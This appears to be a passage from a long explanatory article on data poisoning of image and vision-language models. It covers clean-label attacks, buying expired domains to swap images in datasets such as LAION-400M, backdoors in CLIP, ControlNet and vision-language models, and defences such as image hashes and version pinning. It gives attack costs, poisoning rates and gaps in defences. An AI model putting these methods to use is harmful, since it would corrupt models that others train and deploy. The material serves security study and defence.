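They used a neural network to embed the spoof picture's facial features in photographs of live people, then replaced some of the live photographs in the training data with the altered ones. The altered photographs kept the label "live", which was true of the people in them, and the number of pictures in each class stayed the same.

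The table gives their main results for two public video datasets, SiW and OULU-NPU, and two detectors, STDN and PatchNet. The error rate is the average of the rates at which a detector accepts spoofs and rejects live faces.

| Dataset and detector | Share replaced | Error before | Error after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiW, STDN | 50% | 12.68% | 19.06% | 100% |
| SiW, PatchNet | 60% | 2.56% | 1.98% | 100% |
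| OULU-NPU, PatchNet | 80% | 8.37% | 8.00% | 43.33% |

The error rate in the STDN case rose by half, which an attentive team would probably investigate, although Iwamatsu and colleagues describe it as almost unchanged. The PatchNet results support their claim of stealth much better. The attack's success also depended on the detector and the test. In another SiW test, it couldn't fool STDN without damaging the detector's ordinary accuracy.

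The altered faces differed slightly from the originals around the eyes and mouth, while two other methods left obvious stripes. Iwamatsu and colleagues judged the quality by eye and with a software measure of visual similarity, but they report no trial with human reviewers. A reviewer who has the originals might notice the changes more easily than one who sees only the altered faces.

The attack's main weakness is that the attacker needs either write access to a very large part of the training data or a team that trains on an entire dataset the attacker has published. The experiment also used only one spoof picture for each dataset, so it provides little evidence of how often the attack would work for other faces.

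### What the attacker has to know

For feature collision, the attacker needs the victim's feature extractor (all the layers before the last) and its parameters. Shafahi and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't know the other training images. The extractor may be easy to get, because many teams start from the same public networks. The attack becomes much harder if the team retrains the whole network or starts from a private one.

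Gradient matching normally requires the attacker to know the type of network, but not the victim's random starting point or the order of the batches. Geiping and colleagues also tested it on Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model without revealing its design. They allowed larger changes to pixel values, up to 32 out of 255, and poisoned 0.1% of ImageNet to target one image. The attacker's label was among the model's top five guesses in all five runs but came first in only one.

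To design their trigger, Yang and colleagues need only some pictures from the class they want the model to choose, and no information about the victim's network. An intruder with read access to the store would already have such pictures. Iwamatsu and colleagues also made their poisons without using the spoofing detectors, but they relied on a separate face-recognition model and needed live photographs from the training set.

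### Resizing, compression and augmentation

Most teams process pictures before a model trains on them, which can accidentally damage a poison. Augmentation makes random changes to each picture during training, such as cropping or mirroring it, to give the model more varied examples. In one CIFAR-10 test, poisons made by gradient matching worked 100% of the time without augmentation and 32.5% with it. When Geiping and colleagues applied similar random changes while making the poisons, the success rate recovered to 91.25%. Augmentation is therefore a poor defence against an attacker who expects it, as most competent attackers would.

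Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, so it can blur away the fine changes a poison depends on. But the attack in *Witches' Brew* still worked on ImageNet models trained on pictures that were resized to 256 by 256 pixels and then cropped. Those were standard settings that an attacker could guess, so the experiment doesn't show whether the attack would survive resizing to an unexpected size.

JPEG compression saves space partly by discarding fine detail. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025), which studies image generators rather than classifiers, reports that poison signals tend to lie in that detail and that heavy compression turned them into something close to random noise.

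Stronger changes to an image may survive JPEG compression. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy studied images altered to fool an already trained model in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016). Compression often undid much of the harm from small changes but not from larger ones. In *Shadowcast* (2024), a clean-label attack on models that process images and text, the poisons remained effective in three of four tasks after JPEG compression. Attackers can also prepare for compression by simulating it while they make the poisons.

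An intruder who alters the resized copies in the training machines' caches doesn't have to worry about resizing at all.

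## Replacing images in datasets distributed as lists of web addresses

An attacker who can't get into a private store of training images may still be able to replace images in a public dataset. Datasets such as LAION-400M list only web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images from the original websites. In split-view poisoning, the attacker changes the image at an address after the maintainer has made the list.

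### Why maintainers publish addresses

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, write that maintainers distribute datasets as lists of web addresses because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. The images for LAION-5B, a list of five billion addresses and captions, take up several hundred terabytes. A maintainer who publishes only the list doesn't have to host the images, and doesn't hand out copies of those that their owners have since taken down.

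The organisers of DataComp, a competition to build better training datasets, license their tables of web addresses and captions under standard terms, but the pictures keep their own copyrights. Their CommonPool list has 12.8 billion entries, and *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out that every user has to scrape the web to get the pictures.

Suppose the road-sign team downloads a public list of a million street scenes. One entry has the caption "speed limit 60 sign outside a school", and its address led to a photograph of that sign when the maintainer made the list. The website's owner has since stopped paying for the domain, and someone else has bought it and put a picture of a stop sign at the same address. The team now gets a stop sign captioned as a speed limit sign, although nobody has edited the list.

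### Buying expired domains

Domain names are rented, and if the holder stops paying the renewal fee, anyone else can register the name and put new pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues assume an attacker with little money or skill, who can't edit the captions or add entries to the list. They exclude other ways of changing a picture, such as hacking the website or putting pressure on its owner.

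The researchers examined ten datasets. Three match pictures of faces to named people, and the other seven match pictures to captions taken from web pages. The researchers used two data centres to look up every domain in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it. They counted an expired domain as buyable if a domain seller was offering it.

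The table gives their results and a calculation of how many pictures make up 0.01% of each list. Most of the figures for buyable pictures and monthly downloads are lower limits.

| Dataset and year | Pictures listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | 0.01% of the list | Downloads a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en, 2022 | 2,323 million | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,300 | 7 |
| LAION-2B-multi, 2022 | 2,266 million | 0.55% | 0.02% | 226,600 | 4 |
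| LAION-1B-nolang, 2022 | 1,272 million | 0.37% | 0.02% | 127,200 | 2 |
| COYO-700M, 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 74,700 | 5 |
| LAION-400M, 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 40,800 | 10 |
| Conceptual 12M, 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 1,200 | Not given |
| CC-3M, 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 330 | 29 |
| VGG Face, 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | 260 | 3 |
| FaceScrub, 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 10 | 7 |
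| PubFig, 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 6 | 15 |

Older lists generally have more expired domains, but a new list can contain them too. When COYO-700M was released on 30 August 2022, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000. The maintainers had taken nearly a year to collect the list, long enough for some of the domains collected first to lapse.

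Carlini and colleagues write in their text that $1,000 would buy a share of between 0.02% and 0.79%, but their table gives a different range. They may have updated the prices in only one of the two places. Either way, the share is small, and whether it matters depends on how much poisoned data an attack needs.

### What 60 dollars buys

The paper's best-known claim is that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M for 60 dollars. In LAION-400M, that is 40,800 images. The price covers one year at the rates Google Domains charged in July 2023, so the attacker would have to keep paying to affect later downloads.

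The estimate that $60 would buy 0.01% of LAION-400M is consistent with the rest of the data on that dataset. A budget of $1,000 would buy at least 0.05% of the list, or 204,000 pictures. That is five times as many pictures for about 17 times the money, which makes sense if the attacker buys the cheapest pictures first. The estimate is less certain for the other datasets, because Carlini and colleagues write in one place that $60 would buy 0.01% of every dataset and in another only that it often would.

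These percentages are shares of the addresses on the list, not of the pictures people receive. Downloads from an expired domain normally fail, and the download program moves on to the next address. An attacker who buys the domain therefore supplies pictures that users would not otherwise have received, so the attack is closer to inserting examples than to altering them. The attacker also has to accept whatever captions go with the cheapest domains, and most of those may be useless for a particular attack.

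### Who was still downloading

Buying a domain affects only people who download the pictures afterwards. To find out how many people do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, three with the most listed pictures and three chosen at random. Over the twelve months from August 2022, they recorded about 15 million requests a month.

The researchers had to separate people downloading a dataset from web crawlers and other visitors. They counted an IP address as a downloader only if it requested at least 90% of the listed pictures on their domains, including some from each of the six domains, and if those pictures made up at least half of its requests. For CC-3M, 64 of 2,401 IP addresses a month passed these tests. The table lists only 29 downloads a month, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

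In total they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, although they give the period as six months in one passage and twelve months in another. The true number is probably higher, because someone who spread a download over several machines would fail the tests and not be counted. People also download smaller lists drawn from the large ones. LAION-Aesthetics consists almost entirely of pictures from LAION-2B-en, so its users could receive poisoned pictures without downloading the larger list.

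The researchers' server answered every image request with a "not found" message, so users lost nothing they would otherwise have received. A page on each domain explained the study and offered to return the domain to its previous owner. The researchers stored visitors' IP addresses only as hashes and limited their domain lookups to 500 a second, and their institution's review board judged the study exempt. These precautions were sensible, but because the server sent no images, the traffic study measures only the opportunity to poison a model.

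### Training on pictures and captions

The usual purpose of these lists is to train models like CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP learns from matching pictures with captions, a method called contrastive learning, instead of choosing labels from a fixed list. One part of the model turns a picture a into a list of numbers f(a), and another turns a caption b into a list g(b) of the same length. Training tries to make the inner product

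⟨f(a), g(b)⟩ = f₁g₁ + f₂g₂ + …

large for a picture and its own caption, and small for a picture and someone else's caption. To classify a new picture, a user writes a caption for each possible label and picks the one with the largest product.

Suppose each list had only two numbers. A photograph of a stop sign might be at (0.6, 0.8). If the caption "a photo of a stop sign" is at (0.8, 0.6), their product is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. If "a photo of a speed limit sign" is at (1, 0), its product with the photograph is 0.6, so the model correctly chooses "stop sign". An attacker wants training to move the photograph to, say, (0.96, 0.28). Its product would then be about 0.94 with the stop-sign caption and 0.96 with the speed-limit caption, so the model would choose "speed limit sign".

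Carlini and Terzis showed how to do this in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*. The attacker adds the same photograph many times, each time with a different caption about speed limits. The captions need to differ because the model can reduce the mismatch by changing its representation of either the photograph or the caption. Changing the representation of one photograph is simpler than changing those of dozens of captions, so training tends to change the photograph's, which is what the attacker wants.

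### Three pictures in three million

This takes very few pictures. Carlini and Terzis chose random target pictures and tried to make a model classify each one as a random class from the 1,000 in ImageNet. They succeeded 40% of the time with three poisoned pictures among the three million in CC-3M, and 20% of the time with 15 in a set of 15 million.

A backdoor needed more poisoned pictures. The researchers put a small checkerboard patch on many different pictures and gave them captions that mentioned the target class. With 300 such pictures in CC-3M, or 0.01% of the dataset, the trained model gave the attacker's label to about half of the test pictures with the patch. None of the poisoned models did significantly worse on ordinary pictures.

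The patch covered less than 1% of the picture. In these tests it was always in the top left corner, but placing it randomly worked much better when the attacker had more than about 300 poisoned examples. Random placement also made the backdoor work wherever the patch appeared in a test picture, which would matter to an attacker who plans to use a sticker. Larger models were easier to attack. A model with one million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with five million learned it in some runs, and one with 30 million learned it every time.

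Carlini and colleagues compare the 0.01% of the pictures that an attacker could buy with the 0.01% that produced a backdoor. The comparison is helpful for CC-3M, where 0.01% is about 330 pictures. For LAION-400M, 0.01% is 40,800 pictures, far more than either attack used. But someone who buys a domain can't choose the captions, as Carlini and Terzis could for every poisoned picture.

### Attacks that use the existing captions

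The buyer can get round this by looking for captions that already mention the subject they want to target. Carlini and colleagues tested the idea on their own copy of LAION-400M, so nobody else received the altered data. MITRE's case study leaves out this experiment, which is the paper's best evidence that the attack would affect a model.

The researchers picked ten ImageNet classes, including "apple", and for each one found 1,000 images that had the class name in their captions and were hosted on domains an attacker could buy. The domains for all ten classes would have cost no more than $1,000. They then replaced the 1,000 images for each class with copies of a single unrelated image and trained a CLIP model on the altered dataset. The model gave the unrelated image the attacker's label in six of the ten cases. Each attack changed only 0.00025% of the dataset.

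In the same training run, they tried to make the safety filter that comes with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, reject ten harmless pictures. The filter uses CLIP to recognise sexual content. For each harmless picture, they replaced 1,000 pictures labelled unsafe in LAION's records with copies of it. The filter rejected about nine of the ten.

The success rates are rough because they come from one trained model and ten targets for each attack. The model also learned from up to 20,000 replaced pictures at once, so the experiment doesn't show exactly what would happen with only 1,000.

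The choice of classes also helped the attack, because the researchers used class names that appeared at least 1,000 times in captions on cheap domains. "Apple" is a common word on the web, but far fewer captions mention a 60 speed limit, so an attacker who wants to fool a road-sign classifier might not find enough of those captions on domains that are for sale. The researchers also didn't test a backdoor with existing captions. It could plausibly work, since Carlini and Terzis took their backdoor captions from the training data, but the attacker would need to control enough images with suitable captions.

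Carlini and colleagues also describe frontrunning, in which an attacker edits a page, such as a Wikipedia article, just before the site takes a snapshot, so that the change stays in the snapshot even if editors quickly reverse it. They estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way, but they made no edits themselves and thought that blocks and limits on editing would keep the real figure lower.

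### Looking for earlier attacks

Domains had been expiring for years before anyone published this method, so someone could have used it already. Carlini and colleagues searched for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now served different pictures.

For CC-3M, the researchers had copies of the original images. Among domains with more than ten listed images, they found one that fitted the pattern. A speculator had bought it and was returning an advertisement for every image request. Comparing the files by hash turned up two more domains, but in both cases the original owner had let the registration lapse and then renewed it, and the website had only resaved its images in a different form.

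LAION-400M was harder to check because nobody had kept the original files. The researchers had only the numbers that CLIP had calculated from each original picture, so they compared these with the numbers for the pictures they downloaded later. By August 2022, about 183 million of the 408 million pictures, spread across more than four million domains, had changed at least slightly. The researchers inspected a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

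This is decent evidence against a large attack before late 2022, but a small one could easily have gone undetected. In CC-3M, the search ignored domains with ten or fewer images, and three images can be enough for a targeted attack. In LAION-400M, about one in a thousand of the domains with changes were inspected.

Researchers who need clean data have to rely on the same kind of evidence. *CleanCLIP* (2023), which tests a defence against backdoors, uses a copy of CC-3M downloaded in January 2022. It acknowledges that poisoning such datasets is practical but assumes that this copy is clean. The assumption is probably right, but if it were wrong, the model that the experiments treat as clean would already have been trained on data that someone else had poisoned.

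### A hash for every picture

The defence that Carlini and colleagues propose is to add a cryptographic hash to each entry in the list. When the maintainer first collects picture xᵢ, they calculate hᵢ = H(xᵢ) and publish it with the address and caption. A user who later receives x′ᵢ from the same address keeps it only if

H(x′ᵢ) = hᵢ

In the road-sign example, the stop sign would fail this test because the maintainer's hash came from a photograph of a speed-limit sign.

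If a maintainer adds hashes to an old list by downloading the pictures again, and an attacker already controls some of the domains, the new hashes will match the poisoned pictures. Carlini and colleagues therefore published backup hashes only for datasets where they had the original data or something close to it. Users also have to trust the list itself, so it needs the same protection as the signed manifest of a private store.

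LAION-5B originally came with hashes of the text of each address and caption. These hashes didn't protect against an attacker who bought a domain and replaced its images, because the addresses and captions stayed the same.

### What the check throws away

Website operators also change images for legitimate reasons. They shrink pictures to save space, crop them to fit a new layout or replace them with sharper versions, and any of these changes produces a different hash.

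Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 download of CC-3M with one from 2023. Of the original 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. A hash check would therefore discard 1.8 million pictures, or 62% of those still online, and leave a third of the original dataset.

The researchers don't separate pictures that a website had resized or re-saved from those it had replaced with something else, so 1.8 million is only an upper limit on the number of lost pictures that would look unchanged to a person. They also don't train a model on the remaining 1.1 million, so the effect on accuracy is unknown. The loss probably isn't random, since a website that changes the format of one picture is likely to change them all. Subjects could become rare in the dataset if most of their pictures came from a few such sites.

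A perceptual hash would keep more of the data because it summarises how a picture looks, so it usually stays the same after resizing or compression. COYO-700M comes with perceptual hashes. But an attacker can alter a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so this check is useful against accidental changes but not against a competent attacker.

A team could perhaps recover some of the discarded pictures by checking whether each domain has changed owners since the maintainer made the list, as the researchers did when they searched for abuse. This check would detect someone who bought an expired domain, but not someone who hacked a website or already owned it.

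### What datasets and download tools do now

After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets began to provide SHA-256 cryptographic hashes: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three LAION lists from 2022. FaceScrub and PubFig already had cryptographic hashes. Among newer lists, CommonPool's table includes a hash for each image, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*. MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC came out without cryptographic hashes in 2023, after the first version of Carlini and colleagues' paper had appeared.

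Publishing hashes does little if download programs don't check them. For FaceScrub and PubFig, the researchers examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, and only one per dataset could check the hashes. The larger lists share a download tool, img2dataset, which accounted for about three-quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains. The researchers added an option to it that compares SHA-256 hashes and drops any image that doesn't match.

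That option was still off by default in version 1.47.0, the current release in early October 2026. By default, img2dataset calculates and saves a SHA-256 hash of each downloaded picture, which could help a team investigate later, but it doesn't compare that hash with the maintainer's unless the user turns the option on. The documentation suggests the check for people who want to be "extra safe" and warns that it will drop some good pictures that websites have slightly changed. The user's own resizing doesn't cause a mismatch, because img2dataset calculates the hash from the raw file.

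The reviewers who accepted the paper for a security conference complained that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, and so reveals no new flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that the checks were missing from essentially every large dataset of the previous decade. Their reply is convincing, because a well-understood weakness can still do harm if nobody fixes it. They also reported that LAION's maintainers had made the hashes optional because many users prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one.

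No later study seems to have repeated the expired-domain measurement, so the figures for expired domains date from 2022 and the prices from 2023. More of the listed domains have probably expired since then, but some people who download these lists now check hashes, though nobody has published how many. A team that downloads LAION-400M with the default settings still accepts whatever picture it finds at each address.

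## Uploading a poisoned dataset to a public hub

A dataset hub, such as Hugging Face or Google's Kaggle, is a public site where anyone can upload and download datasets. Someone who uploads a dataset chooses every picture, caption and label in it, whereas someone who buys an expired domain can change a picture but not its caption. The uploader can set any poisoning rate, but people still have to find the dataset, trust it and train on it.

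### Finding a dataset and deciding to trust it

An attacker who wants to reach teams that train road-sign classifiers could upload a new collection of 20,000 photographs, or an altered copy of a well-known dataset, perhaps advertised as a version with corrected labels. The copy benefits from the original's reputation, but it is easier to check than a new collection because users can compare it with the original. If the two are supposed to contain the same pictures, a user can compare file hashes and inspect every file that differs. If the uploader claims to have resized all the pictures, the user would have to resize the originals in the same way before comparing them.

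Users often find datasets through a search or a popularity ranking. A high download count shows that many people or scripts have fetched a dataset, but not that anyone has looked at the pictures. Before downloading, a user can read the description and look up the uploader. The user can also open a random sample of the pictures and search the web for their source.

It is hard to say how many people do this, but two cases involving datasets that weren't poisoned suggest that a fair number don't. In 2019 a retired engineer uploaded more than 2,900 photographs of children's faces to Kaggle and labelled half of them autistic. He had taken the pictures from websites about autism, and nobody could confirm any child's diagnosis. The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks* reports that at least 90 publications cite a version of this dataset.

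The other case is a collection of face images that supposedly showed stroke patients. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*, two critics ran a reverse image search and found that many of the pictures showed Bell's palsy, a different cause of facial drooping. Others showed children and celebrities. According to its description, the collection showed 1,024 different patients, but it had obvious duplicates. Researchers had used it to train a model meant to detect strokes in real time.

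These cases are known because something went wrong, and people who looked at the pictures and rejected the datasets didn't publish papers about it. The cases therefore don't show what share of users are careless. But a user who misses a celebrity among the stroke patients is unlikely to notice a clean-label poison.

### Download, merging and republication

A typical download script requests a dataset by name and receives the newest version. The software keeps a copy on the user's disk, so two colleagues who run the same script a month apart may train on different pictures. They can compare their copies by hash. They can also check each file against the hub's list of hashes, but that only shows that the files arrived as the uploader published them.

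Next, the team may merge the download with its own pictures. This lowers the poisoning rate but makes the bad pictures harder to trace unless the team records where each picture came from. In published research, such records are often poor. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, studied how researchers use datasets of faces and people. Only six of 60 papers they sampled gave a web address or other directions for getting the data. In 42 of 446 cases, they couldn't work out which dataset a paper had used. These figures don't cover companies, which may keep better records.

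Users also republish data in new forms. Peng and colleagues found 35 datasets derived from three originals. Some were cleaned to reduce errors, while others contained the same faces after cropping or alignment. The researchers knew of no systematic way to find every derivative, so the true number is probably higher.

Republishing a dataset can accidentally weaken a poison. Cropping the pictures may remove a trigger in the corner. Removing pictures whose labels look wrong should eliminate most of the stop signs labelled "speed limit 60", but it will leave clean-label poisons in place. Republishing can also concentrate a poison. In the earlier example with 250 doctored stop signs, someone who republishes only the "speed limit 60" class, to help teams that have too few such pictures, raises the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 11%.

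A team that downloads the derived set may be unable to check it against the original, because the description may not name the original. After training, an ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to reveal a backdoor.

### A good record followed by a bad update

An attacker can publish a clean dataset and poison it later. Suppose the first seven versions of a road-sign collection are clean and useful, and other teams recommend it. In version 8, the attacker replaces 400 of the 20,000 pictures. A team that retrains every month with a script that specifies the dataset's name but not its version will receive version 8 without anyone deciding to use it. Any inspection the team did at the start would not have covered the replacement pictures.

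Building such a record takes time, and a good dataset is expensive to make. A thief with an established maintainer's access token, like those Lanyado found, doesn't need to build a record.

Version pinning protects against both. The team writes a specific version's identifier into its script, which then keeps fetching that version whatever the uploader adds later. Hugging Face stores datasets in Git, a system for tracking changes. Git calculates each version's identifier from its contents, so an attacker can't put different files behind the same identifier. A name such as "latest" or "v2" offers less protection because the uploader may be able to move it to another version.

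Pinning a dataset to one version doesn't help if that version is already poisoned. It can even keep a team on bad data after the maintainer has removed it, so someone has to review updates and decide when to move the pin. The review is manageable if the hub can show which files changed, because the team can then check, for example, 400 changed pictures instead of all 20,000. If the dataset is a list of web addresses, pinning keeps the list from changing but not the pictures at those addresses, so the team also needs a hash of each picture.

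Many older datasets gave users no fixed reference to pin. Peng and colleagues examined the management of 38 datasets and found that none had a permanent identifier or was in a shared repository of the kind that other sciences use. Hubs have since made pinning much easier, though most users may still not do it.

### A poisoned dataset for vision-language models

ATLAS contains no confirmed case in which someone maliciously published a poisoned image dataset, so the best evidence of what such a dataset could do comes from experiments. In *CBV*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) designed an attack in which the attacker uploads a poisoned dataset to a public repository and waits for people to train on it. The attacker doesn't know which model those people will use or how they will train it.

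The targets are vision-language models, which take a picture and text and reply in text. Guo and colleagues wanted a model that describes pictures normally but calls the people in them dogs when the trigger appears. They also wanted every caption in the dataset to match its picture. Earlier clean-label methods had trouble with these models because a caption depends on much more of the picture than a class label does.

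They first made the trigger, a faint pattern that covers the whole picture. They used CLIP to adjust the pattern repeatedly, so that adding it made pictures match their captions less well. One pattern works on any picture, so the attacker has to make it only once.

They then found the part of each picture that mattered most to an image model and changed only that part. Earlier methods often left visible specks in skies and other plain backgrounds, where a reviewer would notice them.

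To make the changes, they used Stable Diffusion, which starts from noise and removes it in small steps. At each step the generator calculates a direction, called the score, that leads towards a realistic picture. Guo and colleagues added two further pushes:

s′ = s + M · (λ₁∇S₁ + λ₂∇S₂)

Here, s is the ordinary score. S₁ measures how similar the unfinished picture is to one that carries the trigger, and S₂ measures how well it matches that picture's caption. ∇ is the direction that increases each fastest, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly to move in each direction. M is 1 inside the chosen part of the picture and 0 elsewhere, so the background doesn't change.

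The resulting picture looks ordinary but has some of the features of a triggered one. Presumably the poisoned pictures in the main test show dogs. The model would then learn to connect the features of a triggered picture of a person to captions about dogs, much as in the feature collision attack on image classifiers.

Guo and colleagues poisoned 5% of the data and tested four models on captioning pictures and answering questions about them. The caption score, CIDEr, measures how closely a model's captions match those written by people.

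| Model | Attack success, captions | Caption score without / with poison | Attack success, questions | Accuracy on questions without / with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 85.77% | 131.20 / 121.08 | 84.89% | 78.21% / 74.86% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 83.83% | 119.61 / 112.16 | 85.87% | 77.11% / 75.04% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | 84.12% | 140.33 / 136.67 | 83.58% | 80.31% / 79.36% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 87.71% | 132.43 / 131.31 | 85.55% | 79.82% / 76.85% |

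The five older clean-label methods tested never exceeded 15%. Most of the attacks that also changed the text did slightly better than the new one, reaching 88% to 95% on captions. Swapping other pairs of objects, such as a piano for a cactus, worked about as well as swapping people for dogs.

The attack success rates may be a little too high, because an attack counted as successful if the word "dog" appeared anywhere in the answer, and some photographs of people also contain dogs. The results don't include the rate for an unpoisoned model, which would show how often this happens.

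Guo and colleagues' claim that the poison causes nearly no loss of ordinary performance is fair for Qwen but not for LLaVA, which lost almost 8% of its caption score and more than three percentage points of accuracy on questions. A team would notice this loss only if it had a clean model to compare with, and someone training on a new dataset for the first time usually doesn't.

Poisoning 5% of a dataset would be hard for an intruder or a buyer of expired domains, but it is easy for someone who publishes the whole dataset. At about 29 seconds a picture, the attacker could make the 5,000 poisoned pictures for a dataset of 100,000 in roughly 40 hours. The attack is weaker at lower rates, and for LLaVA it succeeded about 60% of the time at 2% and nearly 80% at 4%. A user who merges the dataset with one and a half times as much clean data lowers the rate from 5% to 2%, but the number of poisoned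 pictures, which may matter as much, stays the same.

The trigger has to cover the whole picture, like the pattern that Yang and colleagues used. Guo and colleagues also tried a small patch, which an attacker could print on a sticker, but they didn't photograph one in the real world. The patch succeeded 78.40% of the time on captions, against 84.27% for the full-picture pattern in the same comparison.

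All four defences tested did badly. Fine-pruning removes some of a model's neurons, but removing 10% left the attack intact and had already begun to hurt the model's ordinary performance. TIJO, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, detected only about 30% of the backdoors. STRIP disturbs an input and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously constant, but the model responded to triggered pictures much as it did to clean ones. Neural Cleanse, which checks whether unusually small changes to inputs can produce one particular answer, detected nothing.

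Guo and colleagues conclude that even state-of-the-art defences fail against their attack. But the four defences date from 2018 to 2023, and all examine a trained model or its inputs. None screens the dataset before training, when the downloader could still discard it. If the attacker published an altered copy of a known dataset, comparing it with the originals might also reveal the tampering. The attack is designed to make pictures look natural rather than stay close to the originals, and the poisoned pictures scored about 0.71 on a similarity scale where identical pictures score 1.

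### Image generators guided by outlines

A poisoned dataset can also affect people who never download it, if someone else trains a model on it and shares the model. Lapid and Dubin (2025) studied this risk in *Losing Control* for ControlNet, an add-on that lets people guide an image generator with an outline, a depth map or a pose as well as with text. They counted over 1,100 versions of ControlNet on Hugging Face and assumed that most people download one that is already trained.

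In an ordinary training pair, the outline comes from the picture it is paired with. To make a poisoned pair, Lapid and Dubin put a logo in the bottom right corner of a picture, drew the outline of the result and replaced the picture with a fixed pornographic or similarly unsuitable image. After training, the add-on followed normal outlines but produced the attacker's image when an outline contained the logo, whatever the text prompt. The generator was unchanged.

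The experiments used 1,000 training pictures from ImageNet, 1,000 celebrity faces from CelebA-HQ and two versions of Stable Diffusion. An attack counted as successful if a separate classifier labelled the output unsuitable and the output resembled the attacker's image.

| Pictures | Generator | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 91% | 100% | 89% |
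| ImageNet | Stable Diffusion 2 | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| CelebA-HQ | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 64% | 96% | 96% |
| CelebA-HQ | Stable Diffusion 2 | 98% | 74% | 92% |

At a poisoning rate of 1%, about ten poisoned pairs were enough for a fairly reliable backdoor in three of the four settings. Lapid and Dubin conclude that the attack succeeds more than 90% of the time at this rate, but in the fourth setting it succeeded only 64% of the time. For faces with Stable Diffusion 2, the success rate fell from 98% to 74% when five times as much poison was used, which suggests that results vary a great deal between training runs.

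Lapid and Dubin stopped a training run early once the attack worked on all 50 validation pictures. This favoured the attacker, because a real victim wouldn't know about the backdoor and so couldn't stop when it worked best. Lapid and Dubin also say that clean outputs are indistinguishable from those of an unpoisoned model, but their table of image-quality measures doesn't include one.

The backdoor's success depended on how strongly the user applied the add-on. Below 0.4 of full strength it hardly worked in any of the four settings, and above about 0.7 it nearly always worked in three of them. Lapid and Dubin tested no defence. A filter for sexual content or a quick look through the 1,000 pictures would easily catch these poisoned pairs. An attacker who chose a less conspicuous image, such as a false news photograph, would be harder to stop.

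People post generated pictures online, and others collect them as training data, so a backdoored generator could in principle poison other datasets. The experiment didn't test this, and the effect would probably be weak. The attacker's image appears only when the logo is in the outline, and ordinary users have no reason to put it there, so most of the pictures they share would be normal. An attacker who knows the trigger could produce bad pictures in bulk and upload them, but could do that just as well without a backdoor.

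### Withdrawing a dataset leaves the copies in use

If a hub discovers a poisoned dataset, it can remove the page, but people who have already downloaded the data keep it. The best evidence of what happens after a removal comes from two unpoisoned datasets that were withdrawn for ethical reasons. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of celebrities' faces, and DukeMTMC was video of people on Duke University's campus. Both disappeared from their official sites in 2019 after critics objected to how their creators had gathered the images and how others were using them.

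Peng and colleagues then looked for copies and found the original MS-Celeb-1M still available from two file-sharing and archive sites. Five derived datasets also still contained its images. They no longer found the original DukeMTMC, but two derived datasets still offered its images. They also found 20 code repositories with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M.

The data also stayed in use. The researchers examined about a fifth of the papers that cite each dataset or its derivatives. Among those published in 2020, the year after the withdrawals, they counted 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC. If the sample is typical, the full numbers were around 270 and 365. In an earlier post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, they had counted at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC's data after its removal.

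Some of these researchers knew that MS-Celeb-1M had been withdrawn. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) describes the withdrawal, then uses a cleaned version of the dataset that a group at Imperial College London had released for a competition. The paper studies what happens to people whose faces are in such data, and a realistic test needed a large dataset.

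Others may not have known. After the withdrawal, the MS-Celeb-1M website held only filler text, and Microsoft told a newspaper that it had removed the data because the research challenge was over. A creator of DukeMTMC apologised, but not through the dataset's official channels. Information was also missing from derived products. MS-Celeb-1M's licence allowed only non-commercial research, but only three of 21 repositories with models trained on it passed on that restriction.

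Something similar happened with the autism dataset. Kaggle removed it, its creator put the files on Google Drive, and two other users had apparent copies on Kaggle. According to The Transmitter, those copies disappeared only after its reporters contacted Google and the creator.

Retracted papers also remain in training data. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched peS2o, a collection of research papers for training language models, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted. It found about a third of them. In a checked sample, 79% had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the collection.

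The withdrawn face datasets are an imperfect comparison for poisoned data because they still worked, so people who cared only about accuracy had no reason to stop using them. More users would probably act on a warning about a backdoor, since ignoring it could harm them. But the warning has to reach them, and a team that downloaded a derived dataset or a finished model may not recognise the original dataset's name.

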